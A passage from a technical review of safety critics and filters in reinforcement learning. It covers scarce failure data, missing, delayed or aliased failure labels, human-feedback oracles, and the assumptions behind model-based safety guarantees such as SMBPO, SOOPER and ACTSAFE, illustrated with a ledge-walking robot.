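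Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measured how much the missing failures matter. Their simulated car has to steer around a circular obstacle. They generated 1,000 expert runs in which the car steered at random but took only safe actions near the boundary. This is what a perfect filter would record if it guarded a random driver. They then added varying numbers of unfiltered random runs and compared the resulting filters with the exact answer. (Their critics are of the kind whose sign marks the boundary of a safe region, but the data problem is the same.)

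| Random runs added | Unsafe share of the data | Accuracy of ordinary filter | Accuracy when unfamiliar counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 8.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Accuracy here is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states classified correctly, so a filter that labels every state safe scores 0.50. The ordinary filter scored 0.50 when trained on only the perfectly filtered data. Adding ten random runs raised accuracy substantially, but accuracy became high only with several hundred.

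The last column shows an alternative to collecting failures. Seo and colleagues train several prediction models and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. This helps a great deal when there is little unsafe data. They set the disagreement threshold with a statistical guarantee that limits false alarms on familiar data. The guarantee doesn't cover missed dangers on unfamiliar data, because they have no labelled examples of those to calibrate with.

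### Collecting failures on purpose

Thananjeyan and colleagues made up for the shortage by causing failures deliberately. For Recovery RL's navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For tasks where a robot arm must pull a block from among others, they guided the arm towards the block and added random noise near it so that blocks would topple.

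The resulting datasets are small but rich in failures. A navigation task had 8,000 stored steps with 455 violations, a block task had 20,000 with 363, and a maze task based on camera images had 20,000 with 3,466. Violations therefore make up about 2 to 17 percent of the steps. By comparison, if a robot fell in one of every twenty 500-step episodes, violations would make up about 0.01 percent of the steps in its log.

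The algorithm trains both the critic and the recovery policy on these data before online learning starts, and keeps updating them during online learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. Every method with a safety critic, including SQRL, had the same offline data, so the data alone don't explain the difference.

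In one of the block tasks, removing offline pretraining made the results much worse, while switching off the online updates did far less harm. Cutting the 20,000 stored steps to 1,000 still gave good results, although 1,000 steps would contain only about 18 violations at the original rate. With fewer than 1,000 steps, performance dropped sharply. This suggests that a small number of well-chosen failures can be enough when there are only a few ways to fail.

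In a test on a physical surgical robot, the arm had to use camera images to reach a target without touching printed obstacles. The critic had 6,000 stored steps to learn from, 649 of them with violations. Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method, but the test included only two competing methods and three runs per method.

In the block task without a moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already active in more than 95 percent of the remaining violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the collision. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was active in none of the violations, which means the critic missed the danger every time. Thananjeyan and colleagues identify the critic's quality as the bottleneck on the robot, even though more than a tenth of the critic's offline data contained violations.

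Recovery RL has no safety theorem. It states that the mechanism protects the agent if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk, and it leaves formal guarantees to future work. A proof would need premises much like those of Wagener and colleagues, and it would be harder because the recovery policy is itself learned from the offline data.

Too little data can also keep a robot from doing its task without making it dangerous. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, trained agents on demonstrations of both success and deliberate violation. In a simple navigation task, agents with fewer than 125 demonstrations earned no reward. They often missed the goal, so the region they considered safe kept shrinking until they stayed at the start. Quessy and colleagues fixed this by deleting recent episodes when returns were low,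 and 25 demonstrations were then enough. But the estimate of violations is trained on the same episodes, so deleting them could remove some of the rare failures a safety critic needs.

### Data from another policy or another world

Offline data are also a problem because someone else's behaviour produced them. According to *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), incomplete coverage biases the value estimates, and the resulting policies are often unsafe or too cautious. When Keswani and colleagues checked their offline critic on the actions their trained policies took, it classified "a non-negligible fraction of unsafe actions as safe", even though their method keeps to actions like those in the data.

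Data collected by a cautious policy can also leave gaps. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) consider a critic trained only on the actions of a safety policy. If that policy never grasps a bag, the critic gets no data on grasping, yet a filter will later have to evaluate grasps proposed by another policy. They therefore mix data from both policies. On a real robot arm, their method raised the rate of safe successes from 38 to 80 percent, but it also used a smoother failure measure, so the improvement can't be attributed to the mixed data alone.

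The same mismatch appears when learning continues after pretraining. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), for example, a policy that pursued new goals led the agent to states rare in the safety policy's pretraining. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple remedy for reward critics, which is to keep the pretrained policy and calibrate a new critic in a short warm-up. A safety critic is harder to restart this way because its warm-up would have to include failures.

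Simulators can generate as many failures as a designer wants, but only failures that follow the simulator's physics. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, warns that different sensor noise, contact physics or motor limits on real hardware can invalidate a safety claim that held in simulation. The robot may still succeed at its task on real hardware, so the broken safety assumption is easy to overlook.

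In Seo and colleagues' block experiments, an ordinary filter lost most of its benefit when the blocks' properties changed. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41 percent of attempts without a filter and 30 percent with the ordinary one. When the researchers changed the blocks' size, weight and friction, those failure rates rose to 52 and 49 percent. The version that treats unfamiliar situations as unsafe kept failures down to 22 percent by intervening in 40 percent of steps, but it left 14 percent of attempts unfinished.

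Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training, is the usual precaution. Srinivasan and colleagues report that SQRL could learn safely with randomised friction and leg masses. But randomisation only covers the variations included in training. In tests for *SPiDR* (2025), agents were trained in one simulator and then run in another, where a property such as mass or motor strength had a value not used in training. Agents trained ordinarily or with domain randomisation broke the safety limits, while those trained with the paper's more pessimistic method stayed within them.

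That pessimism has to match the size of the gap, which the designer may not know. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) notes that SPiDR's penalty needs tuning for each environment in which the policy will run. The paper's own method, Dejavu, trains candidate policies in simulation and runs a statistical safety test on them. Dejavu needed no such tuning, even with simulators deliberately made too optimistic. But the further the simulator is from reality, the higher the paper's bound on the amount of data the test requires.

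## A correct and visible failure signal

Every theorem so far takes the failure labels as given, and even with unlimited data a critic predicts only the event that the labels mark. That event is the harm the designer cares about only if the labels are correct (no safe state is labeled a failure), complete (every failure is labeled) and immediate (the label arrives at the step where the failure happens). The label must also depend only on the state the critic observes, because otherwise the same observation can be safe on one occasion and a failure on another.

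### What each theorem takes as given

| Theorem | Failure signal | What the designer must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | A 0 or 1 from the environment after each step | Nothing about where the failures are |
| Wagener and colleagues | Membership of a known unsafe set | The whole set |
| Thomas and colleagues | Membership of an unsafe set that an engineer specifies | The whole set, and that failure comes soon once it is unavoidable |
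| Wendl and colleagues | A numerical cost for every state and action | The largest possible cost and how fast the cost can change |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume the least. Their agent can learn about a danger that nobody listed, but only by running into it. If the unsafe set is known, an algorithm can also label states the robot has never visited. Thomas and colleagues give examples of what an engineer might specify: a collision, driving on the wrong side of the road, and a spike in a patient's blood glucose. They don't ask the engineer to identify irrecoverable states, because that would require knowing how the system behaves.

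Assuming a limit on how fast the cost can change, called a Lipschitz constant, is a stronger assumption. If the cost rises from 0 to 1 over the last 10 centimetres before the edge, the constant is at least 10 per metre. A plain fall label has no such constant because it jumps straight from 0 to 1.

None of the four bounds contains a term for wrong labels.

### Failures that get no label

Suppose a random fraction $m$ of falls get no label, although each fall still ends the episode. A critic that fits the labels perfectly then reports

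$$Q_C^{\text{labelled}}(s,a)=(1-m)\,Q_C(s,a).$$

If a guarantee keeps the probability of a labelled failure at or below χ, and a fraction $m$ of failures go unlabelled, the true failure probability can be as high as χ/(1−$m$). For χ = 0.03, that is 6 percent if half the failures go unlabelled and 30 percent if nine in ten do.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the failure labels to train the critic and to set the veto threshold, which depends on the failure rate measured in the last round. If the robot falls in 4 percent of episodes and half of those falls go unlabeled, the measured rate is 2 percent and the threshold is 0.0001. If every fall were labeled, the threshold would be negative and no action would pass. Missing labels therefore both lower the risk estimates and raise the threshold.

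Collecting more episodes doesn't correct the error, because it is systematic. An edge with $p$ = 0.002 and half its falls unlabelled produces as many labelled falls per step as an edge with $p$ = 0.001 and all its falls labelled.

Missing labels are also unlikely to be random. Suppose the label comes from a tilt sensor, which detects a robot toppling off the ledge but not one sliding off upright. If a tenth of falls are slides at first, $m$ starts at 0.1. The learner avoids toppling but estimates zero risk for steps that lead to a slide. If those steps earn more reward, nearly all the remaining falls will eventually be slides. The recorded failure rate approaches zero as $m$ approaches 1.

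An engineer can't detect the problem from the critic slack σ in Wagener and colleagues' theorem if σ is calculated from the same labels. A step that leads straight to an unlabelled failure has a true target of 0.99, but the labels give it a target of 0, so a critic that predicts 0 there appears to have no slack.

False alarms usually reduce reward rather than safety, but they can make a relative veto more permissive. If a faulty sensor reports a failure on one wall step in a thousand, the wall looks as risky as an edge with $p$ = 0.001, and every edge step passes the veto even at η = 0. The theorem's bound rises from 0 to 9 percent, and the robot may fall in 39 percent of its crossings.

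### Harm that arrives late

Suppose a rough step along the edge cracks a robot's leg joint, which breaks 600 steps later. Episodes last 500 steps, so no episode contains both the cause and the failure. If a technician replaces the joint between episodes, the harm never appears in the data. If the joint breaks in a later episode while the robot is walking along the wall, the algorithm records the failure at that step. A critic that fits these data perfectly rates the wall as dangerous and the edge as safe.

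Shorter delays also matter, because discounting gives a late label too little weight. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm also depends on prompt readings because its handover rule uses the cost so far. Suppose each edge step causes wear with a cost of 0.001, the limit is 0.03, and walking along the wall has no cost. With immediate readings, the backup policy takes over after about 36 steps. If each reading arrives 50 steps late and the algorithm counts it at the step of arrival, the backup policy takes over after about 118 steps. By then the true discounted cost is about 0.07, more than twice the limit.

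Thomas and colleagues assume that once failure is unavoidable, it follows within a fixed number of steps, which rules out slow harm. Their proof requires a penalty for failure that grows exponentially with that number. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty must exceed 0.11 if the limit is 10 steps and 151 if it is 500. Their experiments plan 10 steps ahead, which is reasonable for predicting a robot's fall but too short for predicting wear in a joint.

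### States that look alike

Suppose the ledge is icy in one crossing out of ten, and the robot's camera can't see the ice. On the dry ledge $p$ is 0.0001, and a robot that stays on the edge falls in 4.9 percent of crossings. On ice $p$ is 0.01, and it falls in 99.3 percent. The critic receives the same input in both cases, so when trained on both it learns a single average risk of about 0.001 for a first edge step. That is about ten times too high on the dry ledge and ten times too low on ice. If ice becomes more common in winter, the average will be wrong too.

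Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that no filter can avoid this problem. Applied to the ledge, their result is

$$\Pr(\text{allow an edge step}\mid\text{ice})\;\ge\;\Pr(\text{allow an edge step}\mid\text{dry})-d_{\text{TV}},$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$ measures how well the observations separate the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If they can't separate them at all, a filter that allows edge steps 90 percent of the time on the dry ledge must also allow them 90 percent of the time on ice. With a sensor that achieves $d_{\text{TV}}$ = 0.3, it must still allow them at least 60 percent of the time.

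Safe operation is still possible. The designer can show in advance that the ledge never ices over, permit only actions that are safe with or without ice, such as walking along the wall, or hand over to a fallback controller. Each option requires knowledge that the critic can't get from its observations.

Past observations sometimes help, since a robot that has just slipped has some evidence of ice. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tests filters that track which states remain possible given the actions and observations so far. In an obstacle task with 50 states and only 3 possible observations, the history ruled out many states that the current observation alone could not. But in a runway-alignment task, where a learned perception system often confused neighbouring positions, the more cautious filter still failed in about a third of runs.

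A good sensor isn't enough if the learned model discards what the sensor measures. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "state aliasing" for distinct situations that a model represents identically. This can happen because the observation contains too little information, or because the model loses a critical feature in compression or combines past observations incorrectly.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested the problem on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter that used only an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while a filter that also used an infrared camera lifted it every time. A standard accuracy check would have understated this difference. A simple classifier was 87 percent accurate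 at detecting overheated wax in ordinary images, but mainly because most of the images were safe. Its accuracy fell to 63 percent when safe and overheated images counted equally.

In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera-only model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one.

Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy for each task. For the wax, they trained the model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera, though earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. For the bottle, they used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past errors. They calibrated it on 50 recorded spills so that about 12 percent of dangerous sequences would pass,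 provided that new runs resemble the recorded ones. The camera-only filter then allowed 14 percent of pours with a full bottle and 18 percent with an empty one. A filter that also used touch allowed 60 percent of pours with an empty bottle. The camera-only filter became safer by refusing most pours, much as Wan and colleagues' inequality predicts.

*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) also uses conformal prediction, but to bound the error in an estimate of the robot's state. Its theorem guarantees that the true state stays safe for a fixed period with a chosen probability. With this bound, the robot's state need not be observed exactly, but the designer must still know which true states are safe.

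### Learning what counts as harm from people

People can often recognise harm they can't define. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give the example of driving, where a complete cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and every other road user. Their evaluator instead watches recorded runs and marks a segment as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. The algorithm then classifies a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

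With correct labels, an unsafe state appears only in unsafe segments, so the learned cost can err only by marking safe states as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. They assume that a true cost lies behind the labels and that the feedback covers every state. The result doesn't limit failures during training, when the learned cost may still be wrong. The majority rule also tolerates some random labeling mistakes. With enough data, it still classifies an unsafe state correctly if the evaluator overlooks that state less than half the time, but the state may get a cost of zero if the evaluator overlooks it more than half the time.

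Supervisors often give even less information, because they stop a run at the first unsafe step. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) spread that one label over the earlier steps. They train a model to predict from the run so far whether it will end in a stop, and use the change in the prediction at each step as that step's cost. In a simulated driving task, moving the stop labels by up to 15 steps or flipping the labels of 20 percent of runs hurt their method less than it hurt critics trained on the raw labels. But the costs in each run still add up to its original label, so a run wrongly labeled safe still has a total cost of zero. The method learns from stored data and has no bound on failures during training.

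In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) prove safety during training for their algorithm, SABRE. Between episodes, SABRE can query an oracle, such as a human expert, about whether an action would be safe in a state the agent has already visited. The agent doesn't need to have taken the action, so it can learn about a danger without failing.

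Suppose the designer knows that a step is unsafe if it ends within some unknown distance of the ledge. The oracle has labelled a step ending at 30 centimetres safe and one ending at 10 centimetres unsafe, so the boundary lies between the two. SABRE permits only steps that are safe under every boundary still possible. It sends the robot to places where an available action is safe under some of these boundaries and unsafe under others, and queries the oracle about that action.

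SABRE is guaranteed with certainty, not just with high probability, never to take an unsafe action. In place of a known signal, the proof assumes an oracle that makes no mistakes, a set of candidate safety rules that includes the true one, and a policy already known to take only safe actions, which for a cleaning robot might be standing still. In a small artificial task with five steps per episode, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and needed labels for about 0.2 percent of the state-action pairs.

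The proof fails if the oracle makes even one mistake. If the true boundary is at 20 centimetres and the oracle once labels a step ending at 12 centimetres as safe, SABRE discards the true boundary and then treats everything beyond 12 centimetres as safe. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the candidate rules including the true one.

The oracle must also classify each action as either safe or unsafe. For an edge step with $p$ = 0.001, someone must already know the risk and have decided whether it is acceptable. If they accept it, a robot that never takes an "unsafe" action can still fall in 39 percent of its crossings.

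*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows for inconsistent answers from evaluators. Its main application is language models, where harm includes toxicity, deception and privacy violations. The algorithm receives no harm scores, only many evaluators' judgments of whether a response is harmless. It converts the share of "harmless" judgments into an estimated safety margin and limits each update to at most half of that margin. With high probability, every policy run during training meets the safety limits, including the slightly altered policies used to find a direction for improvement. The limits apply to the expected discounted total of harm, so individual responses can still be harmful.

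Chen and colleagues assume a known formula linking true harmlessness to the probability of a positive answer, instead of a known cost. They also assume that evaluators are independent, that the starting policy is known to meet the limits, and that near any limit some change to the policy increases the margin. The formula is the most important assumption. In the version used in their experiments, a response with a margin of −0.2, which violates the limit, gets 45 percent positive answers. If the evaluators share a blind spot that raises this to 55 percent, the algorithm infers a margin of +0.2, and asking more people with the same blind spot reduces the estimate's uncertainty without correcting the error.

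The experiments don't test this premise, because simulated evaluators produced all the answers using the same formula. Under those conditions, none of the method's policies broke a limit, while 43.5 percent of a competing method's policies did in the language-model test. The method also needs a great many answers. Halving the permitted gap to the best policy multiplies the leading term in its query count by 256, because that term grows as the eighth power of the required precision.

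### Failures that are easy to recognise

Most of the experiments accompanying the original theorems involve failures that can be recognised without an oracle. Bharadhwaj and colleagues count a toppled block or a fallen four-legged robot as failures, and Thomas and colleagues count falls and a robot's head touching the ground. A simulator can detect these events from its own state, and on a real robot a tilt or contact sensor would catch most of them. For sudden physical failures within a sensor's range, it is reasonable to assume that the labels are correct, complete and immediate.

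The reply doesn't cover gradual wear, a stone the robot knocks loose onto someone below the ledge, or harms that depend on judgement, such as aggressive driving or deception.

A failure that is obvious once it happens may still be hard to predict. In Kim and colleagues' rice task, a classifier using ordinary camera images recognised spills with 99 percent accuracy after they had happened. The labels were therefore almost perfect, but before a spill, a full bottle looked the same as an empty one.

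## Bounded error in a model of the environment

A critic that learns only from its own failure labels can't predict a kind of failure that never appears in its data. A dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, avoids this problem because an agent can learn it from steps on which nothing goes wrong. Suppose the ledge robot has never been closer than 50 centimetres to the drop, but its data show that a full sidestep moves it 20 centimetres. If the designer has marked where the ledge ends, the model implies that three full sidesteps towards the drop from 50 centimetres away lead to a fall. The critic can then train on this imagined fall as if it had happened.

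In return, each theorem of this kind requires the designer to assume a limit on how wrong the model can be, even in places where the robot has never been. The model could be wrong near the edge, for example, if the surface slopes there and a sidestep covers 40 centimetres.

### A penalty that outweighs any reward

Thomas and colleagues assume in their theory that dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), uses one critic for both reward and safety. An action is unsafe if it leads to a failure or to an irrecoverable state, for example when a car is moving too fast and is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. Thomas and colleagues also assume that every irrecoverable state leads to failure within $H$ steps. For the car, $H$ is at most the number of steps it needs to stop. A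 car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared stops in 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps at ten decisions per second.

After a failure, the agent receives a reward of $-C$ at every later step. The penalty $C$ has to be large enough that no unsafe action looks better than a safe one. At best, an unsafe action earns the highest reward for $H$ steps and then $-C$ for ever. At worst, a safe action earns the lowest reward for ever. Once we multiply both discounted totals by 1−γ, the condition becomes

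$$(1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max}-\gamma^{H}C<r_{\min},\qquad\text{or}\qquad C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, this simplifies to $C>\gamma^{-H}-1$. At γ = 0.99 this gives the thresholds mentioned earlier, 0.11 for $H$ = 10 and 151 for $H$ = 500. For the car's 25 steps it gives 0.29. Because the penalty repeats at every step, its discounted total is 100 times as large. (The proof counts one step too few, since the unsafe action itself takes a step before the $H$ steps begin. With the correct exponent, $H+1$, the threshold for $H$ = 10 rises from 0.106 to 0.117.)

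A long horizon also makes the model less reliable, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If the model adds an error of 1 millimetre per step and existing errors grow by 10 percent per step, the total error is 16 millimetres after 10 steps and 138 metres after 100.

### Planning for the worst prediction

The penalty alone would be enough if the agent knew the true dynamics. With a learned model, Thomas and colleagues have the model predict a set of possible next states, $\hat T(s,a)$. The model is calibrated if this set contains the true next state for every state and action. The critic then assumes the worst member of the set:

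$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Repeated passes converge to the same solution from any starting estimate, as with the ordinary Bellman equation. The solution never exceeds an action's true value, because the true next state is always among the candidates. Their theorem states that if some action in a state has a pessimistic value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, then the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. This holds because the penalty keeps the pessimistic value of every unsafe action below that level.

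Whether any action reaches the level depends on the width of the predicted sets. With $H$ = 10, the smallest permitted penalty and a reward of 0.5 per step, an action qualifies only if the next failure is at least about 20 steps away even under the worst predictions. A model whose predicted sets include every possible outcome is perfectly calibrated, but no action qualifies and the theorem doesn't apply. Thomas and colleagues expect this in states far from the data.

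The algorithm departs from the theorem in several ways. It trains several neural networks as models, and the suggested set consists of each network's average prediction. In a continuous space, a handful of points almost never includes the exact next state, so this set isn't calibrated unless the designer fills in the space around the points. The algorithm also trains its critic on the average over the models instead of the minimum, which worked better because the minimum was too conservative and hampered exploration. Suppose one model in five predicts an immediate fall and the other four predict a future worth 50. With $H$ = 10, the minimum is the value of the fall, about −11, and the average is about 38. The robot will take the action unless another one is worth more than 38.

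The theorem also concerns the greedy policy of an exactly solved critic, but the algorithm runs a partly random policy with an approximate critic. The algorithm also collects its first data with random actions, before it has a model.

Random dynamics cause a further problem. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action is safe if some later behaviour keeps the failure probability below χ. Any other action must lead to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. For rewards between 0 and 1, their derivation requires

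$$C\,(q\gamma^{H}-\chi)>1-q\gamma^{H}.$$

They also note that $q$ can't exceed χ. The left side is therefore never positive, so no penalty satisfies the condition. The extension only works if there is a clear gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions. The ledge has such a gap, because a wall step has no risk and an edge step has an immediate risk of 0.001 when $p$ = 0.001. However, the penalty would have to exceed about 1,000.

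In experiments with five random seeds each, SMBPO controlled four simulated robots: a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. Its rewards were similar to or higher than those of four methods without a dynamics model, including Recovery RL and SQRL, and it had a fraction of their violations. Without the penalty, the same model-based learner learned about as quickly but failed more often. Raising $C$ reduced failures further but slowed learning. However, the competing safety critics used discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6, which Thomas and colleagues tuned for Recovery RL and kept for the other methods. At 0.5, a fall ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one.

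### A critic that charges for uncertainty

The algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), allows random dynamics and adds a backup policy. If the model is too uncertain to clear an action, the backup policy takes over. Their safety theorem has four assumptions:

- The next state is an unknown function of the state and action, plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size.
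- The unknown function, the reward and the cost change no faster than known Lipschitz constants allow.
- The complexity of the unknown function is below a known bound $B$.
- The backup policy meets the cost limit under every model consistent with prior knowledge.

To set the complexity bound $B$, the designer first chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the function's values at two points are related, given the distance between them. The kernel determines a class of functions and a measure of complexity for each, and $B$ is the highest complexity the designer allows. A smooth, gentle function has low complexity. With the commonly used squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 1 metre, a bell-shaped disturbance with a standard deviation below about 0.7 metres has infinite complexity. If a small icy patch on the ledge changes the robot's motion in this way, no value of $B$ makes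 the assumption true.

If the assumptions hold, a statistical method called a Gaussian process can turn data into a calibrated model. For each state and action, it gives a best prediction and an uncertainty $u(s,a)$ that shrinks as data accumulate nearby. With probability at least 1−ω, the true function stays within β times the uncertainty of the prediction, everywhere and in all episodes. Vignola and colleagues use the formula

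$$\beta=B+\sqrt{2\big(\Gamma+1+\ln(n_s/\omega)\big)},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of state dimensions and Γ is the information gain, a measure of how much the data could teach the model.

SOOPER's critic estimates the cost of taking one action and then following the backup policy μ. Finding the worst model in the error range would take too much computation, so the critic uses the best prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty:

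$$\hat Q_C(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The handover rule described earlier uses this estimate, so an action passes only if the discounted cost so far plus $\gamma^t\hat Q_C$ is below the limit.

The proof first shows that, for a large enough λ, the critic never underestimates the backup policy's true expected cost. It then goes through the episode step by step, starting from the assumption that the backup policy is within the limit. If an action passes the test, the cost so far plus the expected cost of handing over afterwards is below the limit, so the backup policy can still take over at the next step. The proof assumes that once the backup policy takes over, it stays in control for the rest of the episode, although the rule as written tests every new action.

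### Risks that never turn into costs

The argument fails when harm is random. SOOPER's test counts costs that have occurred, but not risks that the robot has taken and survived.

Suppose the ledge robot's model has no uncertainty left, a slip off the edge costs 1, the wall costs nothing, and the limit is 0.03. At $p$ = 0.001, an edge step followed by a return to the wall has an expected cost of 0.00099, which is below the limit, so the step passes. Until the robot slips, its cost so far is zero, so every later edge step passes too. The robot stays on the edge, and its expected discounted cost is 0.09, three times the limit. Even at $p$ = 0.03 every edge step passes, and the expected discounted cost is then 0.75.

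This ledge can satisfy all four assumptions if the slips come from Gaussian sideways noise and the cost rises steeply but continuously at the edge. The theorem is therefore false as stated. The proof treats "the learner acts" and "the backup policy takes over" as separate cases and wrongly averages each one over all possible next states. But the backup policy takes over only in next states where expected costs are high, while in the others the learner continues with almost its full allowance.

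A designer could fix this by counting the expected cost each action adds over the backup policy, whether or not any harm follows. The performance-difference lemma that Wagener and colleagues use then implies that the limit holds if the discounted sum of these added costs never exceeds the limit minus the backup policy's own cost. At $p$ = 0.001, the ledge robot could take about 35 edge steps per crossing and stay within the limit.

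The flaw matters less when costs build up in small, predictable amounts, as with wear in a joint, because the cost so far stays close to its expected value. It matters most for sudden failures that are unlikely at any one step, which are the kind safety critics usually deal with.

### How large the uncertainty charge has to be

The theorem also prescribes the weight λ. With costs and prior uncertainty of at most 1, and noise with standard deviation $w$, it is

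$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{n_s})\,\beta}{w}.$$

The noise is in the denominator because small model errors matter less when there is more noise. If random noise moves the robot by about 10 centimetres anyway, a prediction that is off by 1 centimetre barely changes the chances of ending up in any given place. With noise of 1 millimetre, the same error means the robot will almost never end up where the model predicts. The factor γ/(1−γ) is included because a different next state can change all the costs that follow.

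For a robot with four state dimensions, γ = 0.99, $B$ = 1, Γ = 10 and ω = 0.01, β is about 6.8. λ is about 20,000 when $w$ = 0.1 and about 200,000 when $w$ = 0.01.

If the uncertainty $u$ is the same everywhere, the penalties add up to 100λ$u$ over an episode. At λ = 20,000 and a limit of 0.03, the learner can act only if $u$ is below about 0.000000015. Averaging out the noise to that precision would take more than 100 trillion observations near each point, or almost 100,000 years at 60 observations per second. Until then, the backup policy controls every step, and the robot's safety depends on the designer's assumption that this policy is safe.

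Wendl and colleagues also prove that the learner's performance approaches the best possible, but the constants in this result are no better. One factor grows exponentially with the ratio of the squared action range to the variance of the backup policy's actions. For two controls that each range from −1 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this factor is above $10^{170}$.

The practical algorithm treats λ as a setting to adjust instead of calculating it from the formula. It measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, for which nobody knows $B$ or β. Wendl and colleagues tried several values of λ in a task where a cart has to swing up a pole. Larger values kept costs within the limit more consistently but reduced performance. None of these values can have been close to the theoretical one, because even with a cost limit of 25, a λ of 20,000 would stop the learner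 from acting until the networks agreed to within about 0.00001.

### Simulated robots and a real race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER in five simulated tasks. They trained backup policies in simulators with the wrong dynamics, then continued learning under the true dynamics. They ran each task with five random seeds and averaged costs over 128 episodes at a time. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five tasks. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every competing method that also stayed within the limit, including Wagener and colleagues' SAILR.

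SOOPER also met its limits without losing performance when the noise wasn't Gaussian, in a test that added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The backup policies had never encountered such disturbances, but were cautious enough to cope with them. This suggests that the Gaussian assumption matters less in practice than the quality of the backup policy.

In a hardware test, the algorithm drove a remote-controlled race car to a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions per second. After training, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the backup policy, and its average cost over five runs stayed within the limit throughout. In a second test, the backup policy came from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and the cost again stayed within the limit. The cost of a collision depends on the car's kinetic energy, so the car could have hit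 a tyre gently and still stayed within the limit.

### Certifying a whole policy before it runs

Other methods in this family decide before an episode whether a whole policy is safe, which avoids SOOPER's problem with risks that produce no cost. An early example, *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* by Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), defines a state as safe if the controller is certain to return the robot from it to a target, such as standing upright. The method finds a region of safe states using a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that has to fall at every step. It checks the fall at points on a grid and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the function can change between them. With 100 points per dimension, a robot with six state dimensions needs a trillion points. Wendl and colleagues add that the method relies on resetting the robot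 after every step.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Gaussian noise, the Lipschitz constants and the complexity bound, but not the grid, the Lyapunov function or the resets after every step. It starts from a set of policies already known to be safe. For each candidate policy, the algorithm uses the highest expected cost under any plausible model. A ledge robot that plans to stay on the edge at $p$ = 0.001 has an expected cost of 0.39 per crossing, so the algorithm rejects the plan before the robot moves. With probability at least 1−ω, every policy the algorithm runs meets the limit on expected cost.

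The algorithm expands the set of safe policies in two steps. It first explores wherever the model is most uncertain, which lowers the worst-case costs of policies already in the set. It then admits new policies that are close enough to an old one. With 500 steps, noise of 0.1, a Lipschitz constant of 1, costs of up to 1 and a remaining allowance of 0.03, the theory lets a new policy's actions differ from the old one's by only about 0.00000001. The number of exploration episodes the theorem requires grows with the sixth power of episode length, and for 500 steps that factor alone is about $1.6\times10^{16}$.

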